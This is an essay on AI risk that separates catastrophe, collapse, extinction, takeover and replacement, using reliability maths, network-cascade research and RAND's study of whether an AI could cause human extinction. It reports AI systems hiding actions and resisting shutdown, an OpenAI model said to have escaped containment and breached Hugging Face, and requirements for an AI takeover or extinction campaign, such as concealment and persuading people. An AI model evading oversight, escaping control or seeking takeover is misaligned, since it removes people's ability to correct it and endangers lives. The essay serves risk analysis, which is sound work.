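# Why destroying a civilization is easier than replacing one, and what that implies for AI risk

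## Damage, collapse, takeover and replacement

Research on AI risk covers several outcomes that public debate often treats as one. AI systems, or people using them, could wreck the infrastructure a society depends on. AI systems could also eventually run an economy that doesn't need people. Wrecking infrastructure is much easier than running an economy, so the ability to do it may arrive years earlier.

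Suppose a hostile group uses AI agents to attack a country's electricity companies. (AI agents are AI systems that use tools and take actions, such as creating files or operating websites, to pursue a goal with little human oversight.) Large regions lose power for months. Hospitals run short of backup fuel and clean water, and many patients die. Engineers restore the grid region by region with equipment from abroad, and two years later the country is poorer but still exists.

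In the next case, no people remain and AI systems keep running. Robots dig ore and quartz, chip factories etch circuits onto silicon wafers to make new processors, and power plants supply the data centres, whose networked servers run the AI systems. When a transformer burns out, robots replace it with one that other robots made. The people could have disappeared for any reason, including a plague unrelated to AI. This case is so demanding because no step can depend, even once a decade, on a person with the right skill or spare part.

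The grid case extrapolates from real events. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on everyday utilities. *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026), from the same month, reports real disruption, but at a single plant and for far less time than the months of nationwide outage in the grid case. Estimates of recovery time vary. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), law professor William Banks expects that a successful breach of part of the grid would leave customers waiting days or weeks. Siemens Energy, a supplier with an interest in the subject, puts utilities' recovery at months in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026). The harm also depends on how services rely on one another. Skinner recounts a US federal advisory council's 2018 warning that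 a hospital with priority for electricity might still be unable to function if its water and sewage systems stayed down. The council also found that nobody understood well how long different services could last without power. The grid case is therefore making a severe assumption when it has hospitals crippled for months.

### Five outcomes

A catastrophe is very large harm to people or infrastructure from which society can recover. The grid attack is a catastrophe because suppliers, engineers and a working government survive it. Collapse is the loss of the institutions, trade and industry that sustain a complex society, with many survivors. The same attack would start to become a collapse if fuel, banking and food distribution failed together and stayed down until the people who could restart them had scattered. Extinction is the death of every human being, which goes far beyond mass death.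 Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have examined it separately.

In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over decisions, and people cannot take that control back. This can happen whether or not people survive or still do the work. In a replacement, an AI-run order maintains, repairs and reproduces its own physical base without people, as the machines do in the depopulated world above. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI takeover and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls machines with that capacity a "self-sufficient AI population".

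These outcomes cannot simply be ranked from bad to worse. A takeover can leave everyone alive and at work. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control of the world while still needing people for key physical tasks. Extinction can leave no successor. If the last person died while power plants still needed human crews, the data centres would eventually lose power and the AI systems would stop. Replacement requires no deaths, since a machine economy could grow up beside a living human population, whose governments might for a time keep the authority to switch it off. Collapse could delay replacement by ruining the mines, ports and factories that a young machine economy would need.

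Other writers group these outcomes differently because they are asking different questions. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out to define "existential catastrophe", the usual academic term for the worst outcomes. Greaves argues that extinction is a useful concept for that purpose, but that analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without extinction. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. That grouping suits Karnofsky's question, which is whether AI could win a conflict with humanity, but it is less useful for finding warning signs. An AI that means to contain people has to keep its own servers running for as long as the containment lasts, while an attacker who only wants to kill does not.

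| Outcome | What has to break | What AI or people have to build | Can survivors recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Some vital systems, or a great many lives | The means of attack; nothing, if the cause is an accident | Yes, with help from places and industries that still work |
| Collapse | Institutions, trade and industry, over a wide area and together | Much the same, at greater scale | Perhaps, slowly and with no guarantee |
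| Extinction | Every human population, including remote ones | Means that reach everyone; no successor | There are none |
| Takeover | People's ability to reverse what AI systems decide | Lasting control, possibly resting on human labour | People may live on, but cannot regain control |
| Replacement | Nothing, necessarily | A complete chain from mines to chips, power and robots | Depends on whether people survive and what they still control |

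### Misuse, accident and misaligned aims

The grid attack began with people who wanted to do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, calls this malicious use and distinguishes it from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. An agent that balances supply on a grid could cause the same blackout by misreading its data, even if no one intended harm.

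Experts take accidents of this sort seriously. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, forecasters considered where a major AI-driven harm event would come from. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They named deliberate weaponization by people less often, about as often as transport accidents.

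An AI system may also work very well towards a result nobody wanted. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. They class its consequences under malfunction, but the mechanism differs from a simple error. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong destination. An AI's "aims" in this sense are the results its behaviour keeps steering towards, whether or not it is conscious. A capable system might also evade correction by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues hold that a severe loss of control would require an AI with the capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that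 capability, and a deployment that gives it the necessary access.

Some real events are hard to classify. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents the incident alongside expert ratings of AI risks. Deciding whether the breach was an accident or the result of a misaligned aim requires knowing what in the model's training and instructions caused it. Misuse could also lead to takeover, if a person deliberately directed an AI to escape human control.

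The cause of a catastrophe matters because a recurring argument in this field covers only some causes. The argument is that an AI that still needs people to run its power plants has a reason to keep them alive. At best, this applies to an AI that pursues its own aims, wants to persist and understands what it depends on. It does not apply to a terrorist group with a capable model or to a faulty controller on a power grid.

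### What a "p(doom)" figure measures

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The post brought "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of doom, to a mass audience. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer from that month, defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, but notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The term can therefore cover three of the five outcomes. The explainer nevertheless lists estimates from several people together: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25%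 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Some of these numbers are for different outcomes, as their original wording shows. Amodei's range, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could mean collapse or a takeover in which nobody died. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, with a deadline. One person could consistently hold both views, so the gap between 10% and 25% doesn't show whether Amodei or Hubinger is more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that month, distinguished takeover from the mass death that might follow. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build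 it without better alignment, and adds that most people could then die.

Surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In 2023 researchers asked AI specialists for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A respondent who expects everyone to die and one who expects everyone to live under irreversible machine rule can give the same answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has the same problem because its researchers put the same question to 241 language models.

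Some writers do specify which outcome they mean. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, defines "x-risk" as extinction by AI only, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, uses p(doom) to mean only extinction. But estimates of extinction still differ in their time limits and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a figure of about 50% from the researcher Geoffrey Irving, with no time limit, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which covers three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, which traced published figures back to people's own words, counts at least four different questions behind them.

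Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute put separate questions to the same panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Another question concerned a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, a threshold still well short of extinction. The median probability of that by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The scenarios make the comparison inexact, but the median estimate for the smaller event was at least twelve times as high.

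The word "catastrophic" is just as broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. More than a million deaths would count as catastrophic, but so would a loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths. A $100 billion loss is about five times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded for 2025, and a large economy would survive it. Axios summarized the findings as a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that could kill millions of people.

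The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock proposes fixing vague predictions by tying each one to an objective measure and a date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting for the date is an unsatisfactory test when the prediction is that all humans will die. Harford adds that smaller losses can be observed and might help predict larger ones. That seems reasonable for judging the risk of catastrophe or extinction. It does not work for replacement, because counting deaths and financial losses doesn't show whether robots can keep a mine or a chip factory running.

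### What to watch

Evaluations and monitoring could both give warning. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, before or after release. Monitoring is continuing observation of AI use, infrastructure or industry for signs of danger. Both are usually used to check whether a system has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a given outcome becomes possible. AI developers write such thresholds into their safety frameworks and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. The right levels are still unsettled, and Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to tell how capable a model must be before it is likely enough to undermine control that mandatory measures are justified.

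A threshold is harder to set when it has to cover several outcomes. A laboratory can test within days whether a model can break into a practice network, and the result bears directly on the risk of catastrophe. No such test can show that replacement is possible, because replacement also requires robots, mines and factories that have already been built and put under AI control. Factories are easier to observe from outside than a model's skills, but a government that waited for robot-run chip factories before acting could already have suffered an attack on its grid, or a takeover that relied on human workers. If damage becomes possible years before replacement, evaluators and governments need to know which signs to watch for and how much time each would leave them to act.

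## Why breaking a complex system is easier than building one

The idea that AI could do great damage long before it could run an economy draws on a much older observation. In the first century AD, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote to a friend about a fire that had destroyed Lyons, a colony about a hundred years old, in a single night. "Increases are of sluggish growth," he wrote, "but the way to ruin is rapid." But he expected the citizens to rebuild Lyons larger and safer, and pointed out that many fallen buildings had been rebuilt higher.

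The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1998) turned the observation into a general principle in *The Great Asymmetry*. He wanted to explain why applied science has played a part in history's worst destruction if scientific knowledge isn't evil in itself. He answered that complex systems can only grow in sequence, each step resting on the last, but can be destroyed in a tiny fraction of that time. When French revolutionaries guillotined the chemist Antoine Lavoisier in 1794, the mathematician Joseph Louis Lagrange remarked that cutting off the head had taken an instant and that France might not produce another like it in a century. Science multiplies the harm one destructive person can do. Gould suspected that 20 people like Hitler had ruled small groups of Europeans a thousand years ago, but bows and battering rams limited the damage they could do.

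Some of Gould's examples overstate the case, because the speed of a blow is a poor measure of how hard it is to destroy something permanently. A single blow could end the moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand, in a moment only because earlier deaths had left one bird alive. Fire destroyed centuries of building in London in a day, but the city survived.

### Decline without an attacker

Ugo Bardi (2011), in *The Seneca Effect*, used a small simulation to ask why a society might decline faster than it grew. The simplest version has a stock of resources, R, and a stock of capital, C. Capital turns resources into more capital at a rate proportional to both. Production then rises and falls along a symmetrical bell curve, and changing the constants does not make the fall steeper than the rise. Bardi got a steeper fall by adding a third stock, P, called pollution. The term covers anything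 that capital generates and that later drains it, including poisoned water and war. In symbols, Bardi's example amounts to:

dR/dt = −k₁RC

dC/dt = k₁RC − k₂CP − l₂C

dP/dt = k₂CP − l₃P

Here k₁ sets how fast capital uses up resources, k₂ sets how fast pollution drains capital, and l₂ and l₃ are the rates at which capital and pollution decay on their own. Pollution grows by draining capital, so it stays small until capital has grown. By the time pollution is large, resources are running short, so capital is losing its supply just as pollution drains it fastest.

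The historical evidence only partly supports this. Bardi notes that the western Roman Empire took about seven centuries to reach its peak and three to fall, but that the population data are too poor to trace the curve. Oil production has good data, but it mostly shows the opposite pattern. *Peak Oil* reports a 2007 statistical study by Adam Brandt of many producing regions, in which output on average rose slightly faster than it later fell. Bardi replies that a company can leave a depleted region for a cheaper one and that oil producers have not had to pay for their pollution, neither of which would hold for the whole world indefinitely. The reply is fair, but it leaves few cases that could test the theory. Bardi's best example is the Soviet Union, a nearly closed economy whose oil output dropped steeply and then recovered after the country joined the world economy.

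Bardi (2018), in *A Seneca Collapse for the World's Human Population?*, adds cases of animal and human populations that crashed quickly. These few chosen examples show that such crashes happen, but not how common they are. The results of related models also depend on their assumptions. In *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), a simulated society collapses if its consumption parameter is higher than its extraction parameter and settles into a steady state if the consumption parameter is lower. Some collapses are so slow that people living through them might mistake them for stability.

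These models all describe societies that exhaust themselves, whereas an attacker chooses what to attack and when. Four mechanisms can make the attacker's job easier than the builder's. A builder needs every essential part, has to keep the parts in order, usually fails many times before succeeding, and relies on skills that nobody has fully written down. Each of these mechanisms can also weaken or reverse.

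### Every part against any part

Suppose a system has 400 essential parts, meaning that the whole stops if any one of them stops. Each part works on a given day with probability 0.99, and the parts fail independently of one another. The probability that the whole system works is 0.99 multiplied by itself 400 times:

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

If a system needs all 400 of its parts, and each part independently works 99% of the time, the system works about 2% of the time. For the system to work 90% of the time, each part would need a reliability of 0.9^(1/400), or about 99.97%. Each part could then fail on only about one day in 3,800, instead of one in 100. Stopping the system is much easier, because disabling any one part is enough.

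Economists have applied the same multiplication to whole industries. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks, and the worker at task i preserves on average a fraction qᵢ of the product's full value. Expected output is

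E(y) = kᵅ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) nB

where k is the capital used, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task goes perfectly. If the quality of two tasks halves, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, however well everyone else works. Hiring more people doesn't fix it either, because the model assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the idea to links between industries and concludes that a problem anywhere in a production chain can reduce output substantially when the inputs complement one another.

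Real economies escape much of this by trading. A country that makes poor ball bearings can import good ones. Kremer argues that trade restrictions do so much damage because they stop firms from bypassing bottlenecks this way. When McDonald's opened in Russia, for example, it could not buy good enough beef there and was not allowed to import any, so it arranged its own production. That solved the supply problem but gave the company more steps of its own that could fail. A machine economy with no people would have to make every input itself, because it would have no outside supplier.

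### Backups and repair

The 2% figure depends on there being no spares. Give each of the 400 parts one independent backup, no more reliable than the original. A position in the system now fails only if both copies fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The whole system works with probability

(1 − 0.01²)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Doubling the number of parts raises reliability from about 2% to about 96% without improving any single part. An attacker who could once stop the system by disabling any one part now has to find a matching pair and disable both.

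Fast repair can help almost as much. Suppose each part runs for 99 days on average and then takes a day to fix, which gives the same 99% reliability as before. If engineers cut the repair time to an hour, each part works about 99.96% of the time, and a system of 400 parts with no backups works about 85% of the time. This is one reason to treat the loss of repair crews and spare parts as seriously as the loss of equipment.

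Redundancy can make a reliable machine out of unreliable components. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) describes a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised, which replaces every wire with a bundle of wires and every component with a network that works on whole bundles. Repeating each calculation and taking a majority vote is not enough, because the components that count the votes also make mistakes. In one example, von Neumann's method replaced a component that erred once in 200 operations with a network whose error probability was 10⁻²⁰. This required 60,000 components for every original one. On reasonable assumptions, a machine built this way, as complex and fast as a brain, could run for a hundred years with about one expected error.

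These results assume that the parts fail independently, but real parts often share a power supply, a software supplier or a flood plain. If a tenth of each part's failures also took out its backup, the probability that the whole 400-part system works would drop from 96% to about 65%. A hostile AI or hacker who found a flaw in software that a part and its backup both used could disable both as easily as one. Shared causes can also make a system without backups more reliable than it would be if its parts failed independently. If all 400 parts always failed on the same days, the system would work 99% of the time.

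Unlike a chain of 400 essential parts, a society can keep working when some of its parts fail. Factories can run at half speed, hospitals hold stocks of medicine, and people find substitutes when something runs out. The calculation shows why a builder's task gets harder so quickly as essential parts are added, but it can't be used to estimate how fragile any actual country is.

### The cost of keeping order

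A working system needs maintenance. Far more arrangements of a machine's parts fail than succeed, so undirected changes, such as rust, wear and drift, nearly always make it worse. Information also needs maintenance. Gács (1986) notes that in computers with unreliable components, even data stored temporarily during a calculation decay unless the system actively maintains them.

Joseph Tainter, who studies the collapse of ancient societies, makes a similar argument about governments and economies. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) quotes him as arguing that more complex societies cost more per person to maintain. In his view, each addition to the bureaucracy or the army eventually brings a smaller return than the one before. His evidence includes the falling silver content of Roman coins between the first and third centuries, which he takes as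 a sign that the state was struggling to pay for itself. Bardi and colleagues built a model that supports the theory, but they point out that the silver mines may also have been running out. They found no agreement among scholars on why societies collapse, and one historian counted about 210 theories of the fall of Rome alone.

Systems that need maintenance are easier to destroy because they decay without it. An attacker who drives away a power plant's crews doesn't need to damage the turbines, because they will eventually break down from neglect. But that takes time, and the crews can come back. A sudden attack on the equipment leaves less time to respond, but the attacker has to do more of the damage directly.

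### Many failures and one success

Builders usually fail many times before they succeed, and how much work they lose each time depends on how they organize it. Simon (1962) illustrates this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Both stop work whenever a customer telephones, and the chance of a call while adding any one part is 1%. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces at every interruption, so Tempus finishes only about 44 per million attempts. Hora first assembles stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger unit and ten of those units into a watch, so Hora loses only a few parts' worth of work at each interruption.

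Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Counting every part either watchmaker puts in place, including those that fall out again, gives about 2.3 million parts per watch for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, a ratio closer to 2,000. By either estimate, Hora is much faster because he builds in stable intermediate stages. A civilization has many such stages, including farms, towns, workshops and trained engineers. Damage that leaves many of them intact sets people back a few steps, just as a telephone call sets Hora back, but they don't have to start over.

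An attacker can also fail many times and still succeed, while the defenders have to stop every attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and takes almost no money or effort, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). AI makes this worse to the extent that it reduces the money or effort each attempt takes.

That sum treats the defenders as if they never react. Suppose instead that after each failed attempt they have a 5% chance of tracing the attacker and ending the campaign. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

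0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

An attacker who could never be caught and had unlimited attempts would be certain to succeed eventually. A small chance of being caught reduces the chance of eventual success to 17%. Defenders can lower it further by fixing any weakness that an attempt exposes, which makes the next attempt less likely to work. Builders, unlike attackers, need their success to last. A power station that breaks down after an hour has failed, but an hour's blackout may be all an attacker wanted.

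### Skills that nobody has written down

Building also takes tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but have not written down. Lavoisier's executioner only had to know how to work a guillotine. Replacing Lavoisier would have taken another chemist with years of training and practice, because his published papers contained only part of what he knew.

Early twentieth-century cotton mills give a rough measure of how much production depends on things other than machinery. Kremer cites research by Gregory Clark, who found that one New England mill worker did as much work as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German ones or nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China. Mills around the world used the same equipment, so better machines could not explain the gap. Clark attributed it to differences in workers' personal efficiency. Kremer doubts that skill alone could differ so much between countries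 and suggests that small differences multiply across tasks. For example, if workers in one mill are 5% less reliable than those in another at each of 20 tasks, their mill produces about 36% as much (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

This evidence shows that a country can own the machines and still get far less out of them. It doesn't isolate tacit knowledge from management, health or effort, so it supports the mechanism only loosely. Chip making, where engineers learn much of the work on the factory floor, is a stronger case. Attackers need expertise too. To disrupt a power grid for long, they need some understanding of how operators run it, which is harder to acquire than the ability to cut a cable. But they need less expertise than the operators, who have to understand the whole grid rather than one weakness in it.

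### When failures spread

In the cases so far, a broken part either stopped the whole system or was replaced by its backup. In real networks, a failure may stay local or spread, depending on which part fails and which other parts rely on it.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared accidents with deliberate attacks in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes joined by 20,000 links. In some networks, nearly all nodes had a similar number of links. In others, called scale-free, most nodes had only a few links and a small number of hubs had very many. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the scale-free networks, removing 5% of nodes at random did not change this distance, because it mostly hit nodes with few links. Removing the most connected 5% doubled it. Once about 18% had been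 removed this way, the network broke into isolated fragments.

The same contrast appeared in a map of the Internet from that time, with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on the average distance between nodes, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network fell apart once about 3% of the nodes, fewer than 200, had been removed in this targeted way. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* describes similar results for food webs, in which species are the nodes. These webs could lose around 95% of their species at random before fragmenting, but only about 20% if the most connected species went first.

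An attacker needs a good map to exploit this, and defenders with the same map can protect the hubs. The study measured only whether nodes remained connected, not the load they carry, so it can't show what happens when electricity from a failed line shifts onto its neighbours and overloads them.

Connections between different networks can be even more dangerous. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled a network of power stations and a network of computers, in which each station needs one computer to control it and each computer needs one station for power. When some stations fail, the computers that rely on them shut down. This cuts other computers off from the main computer network, and the model counts those as failed too. The stations that depend on the failed computers then fail, which isolates more stations, and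 so on until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

Networks that depend on each other can collapse after far fewer failures than a single network. A single network with random links, averaging four per node, keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. When two such networks depend on each other, an initial loss of about 39% of the nodes in one is enough to destroy both. The collapse is also sudden, with about 31% of nodes still working just before that threshold and essentially none just past it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes this as the main difference between isolated networks, which degrade gradually, and interdependent ones, which can collapse abruptly. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs stop protecting a network against random failures once it depends on another, because a hub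 in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

The model makes the harsh assumptions that every node depends completely on one partner and that no hospital, telephone exchange or control room has a generator or a battery. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) lists follow-up work showing that weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt. So besides keeping a building running, a backup generator can stop a power failure from spreading to the services that rely on the building.

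The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how fast a complex system can fail and how much the harm depends on the speed of repair. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, a cascade of failures cut off all customers on both countries' mainland grids in about 90 seconds. Operators restored supply in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Recovery in Spain took about 640 times as long as the breakdown, but still less than a day. In its final report, published by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E (2026), the expert panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including voltage swings, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting. An attacker trying to repeat it would have to find or create several weaknesses at once.

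### How much a destroyer has to break

Two countries lost all their grid power, and neither came close to collapse. Collapse would require many vital systems to fail together and stay broken. To cause that, an attacker would have to keep breaking those systems faster than people could fix or replace them.

Someone trying to cause human extinction faces the same difficulty as someone building a complex system, because every part of the attempt has to succeed. If even one self-sufficient community survives, the attempt fails. Suppose there are 100 such communities, and an attack has a 95% chance of wiping out each one. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 100 die is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if they all shared the same weakness, so that they survived or died together, the chance of extinction would be 95%.

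## How much destruction it takes to end a civilization

In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill every human being if it tried. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they disregarded anything short of extinction, including the collapse of society, and did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

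The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all. Fires in the most fuel-rich areas would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The meteor comparison is the weakest of these points, since a smaller disaster could still kill everyone.

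Disease came closer. The team judged that engineered pathogens could in principle kill nearly everyone they infected. But a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce the population to 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million. Some communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the attacker would have to reach them some other way. The team could not tell whether this scenario was likely, but would not rule it out.

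The team thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. People make more plastic than that each year, but producing the gases would still take a very large chemical industry, and it would have to escape international monitoring. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. It was unsure what AI would contribute.

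The team therefore found extinction very hard to cause but possible. They examined the methods mostly one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. They also acknowledged that the survivors of a collapse would be more exposed to the next natural disaster.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

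- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Causing human extinction, like replacing a civilization, would require an AI to keep operating without people. Most of the deaths in a pandemic could occur while power stations still had crews. By the time only isolated communities were left, most of those crews would be dead, and the RAND team expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". To hunt down the survivors, an AI would need machines that could power and repair themselves.

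Causing extinction by hunting down survivors would require some of what a machine economy needs to replace people, but less of it. The machine economy has to last indefinitely and make its own chips, while the hunt might take only a few years and might be sustained by stored fuel and spare parts.

The gas scenario poorly fits the condition that the AI be able to survive without human maintainers. The gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the planet would remain hot after the AI stopped working. The Sociable's list of the team's minimum requirements for that scenario does not include this ability. Vermeer's claim that any attempt would fail without all four conditions therefore looks too strong, at least for an AI that did not need to outlast the people it killed.

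The requirement of an extinction objective is also questionable. Vermeer argues that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible because each would take a long, difficult effort. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or intending to harm people. For example, the growth of a machine economy might heat or pollute the planet beyond what people could survive. That would require AI to control a huge industrial base, so it could only happen once replacement was well advanced.

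Sienicki and Sienicki nevertheless agree with RAND that extinction needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts it must explain why nobody would stop the harm in time, why no dispersed population would survive it, and why any survivors could not adapt. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. For example, a model's ability to break into a power company shows that it can start a disaster, but is little evidence of whether remote farming communities would survive one.

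### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argued that an AI could likewise take control with relatively few deaths and then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan" if it wanted to. A commenter on the post wrote that the AI would have billions of years to do so.

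The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The percentage covers one bombing but not the days of fighting before it, and the Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already on its soil. The occupation also ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany. A takeover has to be irreversible, so an AI that planned to use its billions of years would have to keep control throughout them.

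Even so, the reply defeats part of RAND's reasoning, because some of the obstacles RAND identified exist only if the AI has to work in secret among people who could stop it. An AI that ruled openly would not have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors, and it could order people to build one. Communities that isolated themselves from a pandemic would gain time, but an AI with no deadline could wait for them to come out. Even the finding on nuclear war depends on today's number of warheads, and a ruling AI could have more made.

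Even with unlimited time, an AI that wants to continue existing would have to replace human labor before killing everyone. If it ruled the world but relied on human crews to run its power stations, it could not kill the last of those crews without shutting itself down. The likely order is therefore takeover, then machines that can maintain themselves, then extinction. RAND's result is strongest as a finding about sudden extinction in a world that people still control.

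The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. That is fair, because showing that three methods are difficult does not show that every method is. But the post does not describe a fourth. It suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media or hire them with stolen money, which would help it gain control or carry out a plan but would not by itself kill everyone.

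### How many survivors are enough

RAND's threshold of a few thousand people assumes the survivors could find food and one another. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez looked at what would happen to survivors after three disasters of increasing severity. The judgements below cover extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
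|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, much lower, at 100 to 1,000. Even a population below that minimum might still survive. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. The greater danger for a few thousand survivors is that they would be scattered in small groups, each of which could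 starve or die in a natural disaster.

Rodriguez expects that stocks left behind by the dead would feed the survivors for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm. Learning might be hard. When the Franklin expedition was stranded in the Arctic, more than 100 men slowly died because they did not know how to hunt in a region where the Inuit lived well. But one to two billion people today are already subsistence farmers. After the disaster that killed half of humanity, Rodriguez expects tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely even if modern food, water and power systems never came back.

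The case for survival depends heavily on how the survivors are divided. Suppose 800,000 people are left in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

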